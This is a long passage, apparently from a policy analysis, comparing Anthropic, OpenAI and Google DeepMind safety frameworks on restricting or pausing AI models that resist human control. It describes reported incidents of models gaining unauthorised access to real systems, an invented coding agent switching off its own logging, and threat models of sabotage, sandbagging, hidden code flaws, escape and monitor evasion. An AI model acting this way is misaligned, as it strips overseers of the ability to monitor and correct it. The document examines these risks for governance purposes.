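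Only that appendix mentions evidence for a restart. After the incidents of 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking for the status of an internal research model involved in a June incident. The office also asked whether the company would hold off on training runs or deployments until METR had completed an independent review. A reader could not answer either question from version 3.4, because it doesn't link a model's status to an incident or to a review's outcome.

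The competitor clause in Appendix A describes three situations that bear on whether Anthropic may set its commitments aside. The last row of the table is not from the appendix and shows what they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
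| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall safety measures, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell how good they are | No commitment to delay |

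A pause would disadvantage Anthropic most in the situation in the last row, which is probably also the most likely one in a close race. "Highly capable" covers only models that cross the automated research threshold. In the first situation, Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It could therefore release a model because of a rival's progress, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model.

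Anthropic keeps the freedom to do more than it has promised. Since version 3.1 of its policy, it has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It halted some evaluations and training in 2026, but the policy didn't require this, and future management could decline to do the same without breaking a commitment.

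Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It has issued five versions since February. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

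Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that it handles legal requirements, including the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy. Under SB 53, a promise in the compliance framework would bind Anthropic in a way that the voluntary policy does not. Anthropic may therefore have made commitments under California law that are missing from version 3.4 of the policy.

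### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic now makes its case on misalignment in its Risk Reports. It published one on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in three of these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

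The higher rating doesn't change what Anthropic must do, because version 3.4 attaches no safeguard or restriction to ratings of "low" or "very low". If Anthropic finds that the risk across the industry is high and relies on its small share of that risk to justify going ahead, it must analyse its competitors and explain its advocacy, but a "low" rating is well short of that condition.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He notes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. He would have leaned towards "medium", and he doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between these ratings.

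Anthropic also concluded that its models could not yet replace its research staff and had not doubled the pace of AI progress. This meant no model counted as highly capable, so neither commitment to delay in Appendix A applied unless such a model was imminent.

The argument on misalignment depends heavily on Anthropic detecting harmful behavior. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, sets out this argument. The report identifies eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, passing hidden flaws to its successors, or escaping the company's control. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, a model trying to cause such harm would probably need several attempts. Some would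 be monitored, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm.

Each step depends on the one before it, and Mowshowitz uses Anthropic's own record to criticize the detection step. By his account, an evaluation gave models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and they broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. This is strong evidence that the company could miss misconduct in its testing environments, but weaker evidence about internal coding work, where Anthropic runs a dedicated monitoring system. Mowshowitz reports that this system does not cover everything either. According to the LessWrong post, when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

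Anthropic's monitoring would have some chance of catching the agent in the invented case. According to Mowshowitz, the monitors look for, among other things, attempts by a model to reduce the "observability of itself or other agents". Automated filters pick out the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 a week and escalate them "as needed".

The final step in the LessWrong post is the likelihood that Anthropic would mitigate a problem it had caught. The post doesn't list the mitigation measures, so they may or may not include limiting a model's deployment. Mowshowitz finds the report similarly vague about the risk that a model hides flaws in code to help a later model. He quotes Anthropic's belief that "such mitigation should be possible" and that the company would invest what was necessary. He asks when that would be required and what it would involve, and he wants Anthropic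 to answer with an if-then commitment.

Anthropic did limit one model in advance. Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5, went through a review before staff could use it, and Anthropic first deployed it only in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but that does little to reduce the risk from using it inside the company.

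No outsider had to review the August report. Version 3.4 requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review at any time, but according to Mowshowitz it did not request one for this report.

Even so, the report contains much that outsiders could not otherwise have learned. Mowshowitz lists several mistakes in training and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He had been sceptical of Risk Reports but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

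### The dispute over the pause pledge

Anthropic defends the rewrite partly with the argument about competitors. It also says that fixed lists of safeguards had proved "overly rigid" for abilities that nobody yet understood well, so it made more sense to specify what a developer must argue than which controls it must install. The argument about competitors has some merit. If Anthropic stopped for a year and a less careful company took its place at the frontier, the world might well be no safer. A pledge that Anthropic would abandon under pressure also gives false comfort.

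Mowshowitz thinks the rewrite leaves little that binds Anthropic. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the design relies on flexibility and "strong" arguments, and that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". He expected the company mostly to do what it believed was right, and saw nothing in the document likely to stop it. In August he judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what looked like good decisions about which models to release. But he argues that frameworks were originally meant to settle in advance what would follow if a danger appeared, and that developers should honour a threshold even if they later decide it was badly drawn.

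GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously sided with Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". GovAI values the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It thinks whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

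GovAI's argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge, but nobody can check that because, by Anthropic's account, the situation it feared had not arisen. The argument about competitors also justifies only part of what Anthropic removed. A long pause in training could let a rival take the lead, but suspending forty coding agents' permissions for two days while someone reconstructs the missing logs would delay Anthropic far less. Anthropic could publish a rule for such suspensions and still refuse to pause development unilaterally.

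## What does OpenAI say it would do?

OpenAI has published a rule for suspending a model that seems to be breaking its limits, but in a blog post rather than in either of its two frameworks. Staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model is doing. The older Preparedness Framework explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment at only one threshold. The newer Frontier Governance Framework explicitly covers loss of control but leaves the choice of restrictions to OpenAI's response teams.

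### How the two documents fit together

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, is the company's own policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to watch for and what to do when a model acquires them. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet its legal duties. It serves as the framework California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of OpenAI's safety policy under the European Union's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where the company's practices go beyond the law.

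The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the legal document covers fewer models, applying only to those OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework can apply to any agent used only inside the company, provided the agent is a substantial advance on earlier systems.

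In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, the higher of the framework's two levels. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework. Version 2 still appeared to be current at the start of December, so OpenAI's most recent rules are in its posts, which it can replace without going through the framework's revision process.

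### The threshold that triggers misalignment safeguards

The Preparedness Framework has three "tracked categories" of ability that OpenAI measures before each major deployment. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level when it creates a new kind of danger.

| Tracked category | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
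| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

Only the cybersecurity row mentions misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods might bypass the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. That is a good reason to include the requirement in the cybersecurity row, but a weak reason to leave it out of the others. The agent in the invented case needed no hacking skill to switch off its own logging, because it already had permission to edit the code.

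OpenAI introduces its self-improvement category by warning that such models could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". A model reaches High in this category when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. At that point OpenAI requires security controls against theft and intrusion, but says nothing specific about whether the model might sabotage the research. Anthropic's old policy required a written argument about misalignment at a roughly similar level of ability.

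OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale internal deployment" either. Forty copies of a coding agent might qualify or might not.

OpenAI puts abilities closer to resisting control in a second group, the research categories. These are abilities it is still working out how to measure, or that it watches because they could weaken its other safeguards. They include autonomous replication, which covers a model's ability to "resist shutdown"; sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use; and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that supervise it or planting flaws in safety code. The tracked categories cover only a model's abilities, but for sandbagging and undermining safeguards OpenAI also looks at its tendencies.

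OpenAI commits to studying the research categories and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It lists further steps only as "potential" responses, not obligations. One would require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that can act alone over long periods and has reached High in any tracked category. This would close the gap in the self-improvement row. Another, which would fit the invented agent well, would require OpenAI's case for its safeguards to hold up despite any tendency it had found in the model to undermine them.

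It is reasonable to keep these abilities off the main list. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it judged that its account of how long-range autonomy and self-replication would cause harm was not mature enough. The history of xAI's MASK threshold also shows why a developer shouldn't choose a number just to have one. But a developer can require a response to observed sabotage before it knows how to measure a model's potential for sabotage.

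Where the framework does require safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI describes five claims it could make, and one or more of them must cover every plausible route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out such tasks by itself.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to prevent the harm.
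- It lacks the access it would need.

In the invented case, the missing logs would badly weaken the fourth claim and cast doubt on the third. OpenAI lists an uneditable record of agents' actions among the safeguards that could support the fourth claim. It describes all these safeguards as illustrations, so a particular model may not have them.

### What "halt" requires

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this would let development resume once the standard was written down, before the safeguards had been built or shown to work. But the framework also says that a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and that OpenAI's approach must withstand misalignment as well as malicious people. Together, these passages most naturally mean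 that OpenAI would stop, set a standard, meet it and then continue. However, Version 2 contains no Critical standard, and its lists of safeguards and security practices are for the High level.

Outsiders describe the duty differently. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause development at Critical to allow time to develop further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards are in place. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause covering only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

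That may have been a reasonable way to apply the framework. If the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, work that met them could go ahead. OpenAI did not make this argument in the post. It could also have argued that a model had not definitely reached Critical just because OpenAI could not rule it out. That second argument would be hard to reconcile with the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

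### Who decides, and when a rival matters

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's members and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

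OpenAI has an emergency process for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly, for instance because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The advisory group can process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. This is closer to what the engineer in the invented case needs than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but it requires a risk of severe harm, and three hours of missing logs might not qualify. The case more likely falls under OpenAI's promise to check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient when there is reasonable evidence that they are failing. That promise only requires a review, so the agents could keep running in the meantime.

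Version 2 also gives safety drills a lower priority. OpenAI says it prefers to have people continuously attack and assess its safeguards. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not give staff practice at taking a model out of service under pressure.

The competitor clause allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards in a given area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

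The clause is stricter in one way than Anthropic's commitment to delay, which lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. To use the clause, OpenAI needs evidence about a rival's safeguards and has to tell the public. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the clause depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

OpenAI would also find it hard to confirm what happens inside another company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complains of having to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If so, OpenAI could rarely invoke the clause honestly. Without invoking the clause, the advisory group may still consider the risk that other developers' models already create when it decides whether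 OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this publicly.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, now want the industry to share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They want proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. The test for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Common rules would reduce the need for a competitor clause, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce them.

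### Does the Preparedness Framework guarantee anything?

A paper published in 2025 argues that the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practice. Much of the framework's text supports this. Table headings call the required safeguards "guidelines", and OpenAI describes its examples as neither definitive nor comprehensive. The test for releasing a High model is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI, which wants to release the model, decides what is sufficient. The chief executive can accept the remaining risk over the advisory group's objection, and OpenAI can rewrite the framework.

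The argument is less convincing on security. OpenAI writes that it "will require" a list of practices for High models, including restricted and logged access, independent audits and staff on call around the clock. These are specific enough for an auditor to check. The list does appear in an appendix of illustrative material, and the chief executive still makes the final decision. But if a rule is no guarantee because a chief executive might override it, the same objection applies to almost any company's policies, not just OpenAI's.

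The paper's claim is much better supported on misalignment. OpenAI has to make a convincing internal case that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, but its policy doesn't require any particular safeguard. It could rely on tests of the model's values and leave out the uneditable logs, for example. Some flexibility is sensible while the methods are unproven, but it also means that outsiders can't show OpenAI has broken its policy just because a safeguard is missing.

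### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework treats loss of control as a separate risk. OpenAI's core definition of it is nearly the same as Microsoft's and xAI's. The definition expressly includes a model that evades its developer's or user's controls, and one that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

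OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for this risk.

| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Subtly underperforms when told to |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests | Hides flaws in software that survive expert review |
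| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of control | Acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

No tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. The tiers also combine how good a model is at its work with how well it can hide, though a model could be mediocre at its work and good at lying. The agent in the invented case might belong in Tier 1, since turning off a log takes little skill, but its conduct would still require an urgent response.

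If monitoring can no longer rule out that a model is evading control, as in the third tier, a clean monitoring record is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. A developer would need other evidence or much tighter limits on access, and OpenAI does not resolve this problem. OpenAI's general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce that risk, but it doesn't say how much loss-of-control risk is acceptable. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved" for further development and internal use. This implies that other models may not be, but OpenAI does not promise to halt their development.

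OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework summarises. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams investigate its cause, scope and effects and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" it. OpenAI then makes longer-term fixes and, if needed, conducts a retrospective review. It also checks whether the event meets a legal definition that requires a report, such as California's "critical safety incident", and gathers the information authorities need before the deadline.

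The engineer in the invented case would have somewhere to report her discovery, and she would not have to prove first that the model was dangerous. What OpenAI did next would mostly be a matter of judgement. The framework's section on safeguards names only one restriction, withholding deployment, which is the mildest. For an incident, OpenAI promises containment but doesn't say whether that means cutting permissions, stopping the other forty copies or taking the model offline. An OpenAI spokesperson has told TechCrunch that the company can take such measures and has done so. The full response plan may well set out when and how OpenAI would use them, but the public framework doesn't require any particular measure. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on who decides about deployment, and doesn't name anyone who can order an emergency restriction.

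### The rules in the 2026 posts

OpenAI became more specific after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Its August post covers training and testing. A post in late September covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe it. The third post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, covers the stages from research through use by employees to public release.

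Their wording ranges from rules already in force to hopes.

| What OpenAI says | Post | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for research work that runs untrusted code | August | Required, with some work paused until it complies |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | August | Required |
| Pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false | August | "Expected" of staff |
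| Revise the Preparedness Framework | August | Planned, with no date |
| Written safety case before frontier reinforcement learning | September | Recommended; partly required by November |
| A veto for each of several senior managers | September | Recommended |
| Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | September | Recommended |
| No live internet access in frontier training | November | In force |
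| Safety review before a model moves to the next stage | November | Required |

The 30-minute rule matters most for a model that resists control. It is triggered by what a model does, whatever its rating, so nobody has to establish what the model intended. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks contains a similar rule, and Anthropic's policy doesn't either.

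The rule has limits. OpenAI pages its research, safety and security teams but doesn't say whose view prevails if they disagree. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern, so an agent could run for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues had already questioned a delay half as long. The rule also depends on the monitors flagging a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they missed it and an engineer found the problem by chance, she would have to rely on the incident plan, which doesn't specify its restrictions. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its "current implementation", so it may change without a new framework.

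The September guidelines would help settle who decides. According to IT之家, a research head or vice-president, a safety lead and the chief scientist would be among those reviewing the safety case for a training run, and each reviewer should be able to veto it. The managers responsible for the run should also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would be a considerable change, because the chief executive can currently bypass the advisory group, but OpenAI has not said that a veto would bind him.

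The guidelines also recommend tracing everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that staff can undo its influence where necessary. Unlike most containment measures, this one deals with what the model has already affected. The engineer in the invented case would need something similar for the morning's code changes.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, according to the Indian Express. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun to carry out the recommendations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried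 it out.

By November, OpenAI had made part of the aspiration a requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This gives staff a definite point at which to refuse permission. It would be easier to judge how demanding the requirement is if OpenAI published a case it had approved or rejected. OpenAI's *Control Room* also describes a central system that can stop research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so most of the delay would come from making that decision.

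The November post extends the rules to models that employees use for practical work. OpenAI says it relies on several protections, including sandboxing, monitoring, alignment training and system-level controls, so that one failure need not lead to harm. Sandboxing and monitoring matter most in research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once employees start using a model, it may reach the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then depends more on system-level controls and the model's own good behaviour, even though this is the riskiest period for an internal coding agent.

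OpenAI offsets this by now monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, whereas in August it required monitoring only for Astra. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The advisory group "may" take part in these decisions, so its involvement is not guaranteed. OpenAI cites its training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of taking more time when a model does not meet its standards.

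Under the November rules, OpenAI should be monitoring the agent in the invented case, and an alert about the disabled logging might well reach somebody before noon. If staff applied the August rule, they would pause the agent's work unless they could quickly explain what had happened. OpenAI has not said whether they would also pause the other forty copies, and it has not published what evidence would allow the agents to restart. A safety review is due when a model advances to a new stage, but the published rules don't clearly require a new review before a paused agent returns to its old job.

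## What does Google DeepMind say it would do?

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may not release a model that might be able to undermine human control, or use it for the riskiest work inside the company, until an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that body. The framework also contains no commitment to shut down a model that has begun to resist control, or to suspend it while staff investigate.

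These rules come from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### How misalignment entered the framework

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff trace the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum abilities it would need. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with major cyberattacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

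The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, added "deceptive alignment", which Google uses to mean the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). The summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) mentions detection and monitoring for this risk, but deployment procedures only for misuse. Google's thresholds for deceptive alignment were based on "instrumental reasoning" and were meant to warn when a model starts to think deceptively, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

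Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. Flynn and colleagues wrote that it addressed future scenarios in which misaligned models "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI used much the same three verbs in 2026. Axios featured Google's addition in its headline, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

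The practical changes were narrower. Google attached its new procedures to the thresholds for AI research, because a model that reaches them might act without direction and would probably become part of Google's own development process. It also extended its safety reviews, which had covered public launches, to large-scale internal use of such models. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google still called its treatment of misalignment itself "an exploratory approach".

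In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one category. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a lower set of thresholds for risks of "significant but not severe" harm, and made its misalignment threshold one of them. This threshold replaced the instrumental reasoning thresholds of February 2025, which had been critical levels, at least in exploratory form, but the new one comes with a defined process.

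### What a model must be able to do

The threshold is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it works in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

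This is a better trigger than xAI's old honesty score because it concerns the relevant ability. The wording "cannot rule out" also places the burden of proof on Google. But the trigger is still an ability, so if Google had rated the model below the threshold, the agent in the invented case could switch off its own logging without triggering these provisions.

The critical levels in the same category measure something else, a model's contribution to AI research.

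| Threshold | What the model can do, or has done | Safety case | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth and Situational Awareness (tracked) | Might significantly undermine human control if Google adds no safeguards | Not required | No level given |
| AI research acceleration (critical) | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Required | Level 3 |
| AI research automation (critical) | Can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Required | Level 4 |

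The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation. A higher number means stronger protection for a model's parameters. Google notes that this protection also guards against a model that tries to copy itself outside the company.

A model that was good at evading oversight but mediocre at research would therefore never need a safety case. Google describes the stealth threshold as a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", which explains the lighter treatment. Even so, a model that might significantly undermine human control seems to pose a risk of severe harm, since a coding agent with broad access could do serious damage without being an outstanding researcher.

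The research thresholds also have problems. Google could confirm that a model had reached the acceleration level only after the model had sped up AI progress. The automation level depends on cost, so a model that did the work at three times the cost of human staff would not reach it. Anthropic's threshold allows for about five times the cost, though it requires a model to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers. Google also doesn't say whether "any team" means one team or every team.

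Google applies its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development and makes lighter checks after training runs, but its only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a new model's first release outside the company. This timing matters most for models that are never released, which Google could use internally before anyone has established whether they have crossed the stealth threshold.

### What Google must show, and to whom

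Once a model reaches the stealth threshold, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments", which estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Google can accept that risk if its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if the model, whatever its abilities, is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

The second ground is weakest for exactly the models it would apply to, because a model with high situational awareness may recognise a test, as Meta's Muse Spark often did. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's newest model has much higher situational awareness than earlier ones. Good behaviour in tests is still some evidence, but it would be a poor reason to do without safeguards.

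At the critical levels, Google must add a safety case. For AI research and misalignment, the case may draw on how well the safeguards work against a model of that ability, what is known about the model's tendencies, and how severe related events have been. Google doesn't commit to publishing the safety case.

Google identifies the reviewer only as "the appropriate governance function". Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Google writes that responsibilities are clearly defined across the organisation, but the framework doesn't identify who holds them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI name the chief executive and the officer or group that advises him. Google involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate". The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall, but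 calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Withholding, restricting and shutting down

The strength of each promise depends on its verb.

| Action | Google's wording | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model at a tracked or critical level | Releases "take place only after" internal approval | Firm |
| Put such a model to high-risk use inside Google | Same wording | Firm |
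| Add safeguards if the risk of internal use is unacceptable | They "will be applied" | Firm, but Google chooses the safeguards |
| Limit what the model can reach or do | Safeguards "may include" this | Optional |
| Revise the risk assessment after an incident | It "may be updated" | Optional |
| Reach a given level of security | "We recommend" | Google may judge a lower level adequate |
| Tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk at a critical level | "We aim to share" | Aspiration |
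| Shut down a model or take it offline | No provision | None |

Google's commitment to withhold a model goes further than the mildest restriction usually does, because it also covers high-risk internal use. This means work by Google employees that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. In 2025, Google instead referred to "large-scale" internal use. The new wording is better for restricting models that resist human control, since a single agent with the right access can be dangerous.

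METR credited version 3.0 with conditions for halting development as well as release. Version 3.1 requires Google to reduce the misalignment risk before release or high-risk internal use, but "not further development", for which it requires only adequate security. Google would presumably stop development if security were inadequate, but it describes only when a risk is acceptable, not what it would do about an unacceptable one. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper because it requires safeguards during the development of a model at its Critical level.

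Google also promises a "response plan" when a model reaches the alert threshold for a critical level. The plan is meant to prepare for later models that reach the level itself, rather than to contain the current model. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google sets no alert threshold below the stealth threshold, so a model that comes close to it doesn't trigger a response plan.

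The framework would give the engineer in the invented case little help. She has found three hours of missing logs, but the framework doesn't specify any event that requires a response. She could report the gap, and Google "may" then revise its assessment of the model. Google does not name a person who can restrict the agent, or say whether the other forty copies would keep running. If Google had approved the agents for high-risk work, it doesn't clearly commit to suspending that approval while staff investigate.

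Google also does not say what evidence it would require before a restart. It promises to submit material updates to a safety case for review, but a model that has reached only the stealth threshold has no safety case to update.

Google is partly stricter than its rivals about setting its own rules aside. It may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and less protected when it judges safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't list that factor for misalignment. For security, however, Google may accept a level below its recommendation if that level matches the protection given to comparable models. It also writes that Level 4 security "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", so it hasn't clearly committed to adopting that level alone.

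### The framework applied to Gemini 4 Argon

Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google initially limited access to the model, announced in autumn 2026, to a small group of testers while it worked with the US government on access in the US. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a full section on loss of control. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

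Google was less sure about stealth. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the threshold. Version 3.1 sets no consequence for approaching a tracked level, but Google added safeguards anyway, including a system that monitors agents and responds to what they do. Digital Trends reports that this monitoring is meant to let the company stop the model when needed. Google therefore seems to have the means to halt a misbehaving agent, but its framework lacks a rule for when to use them.

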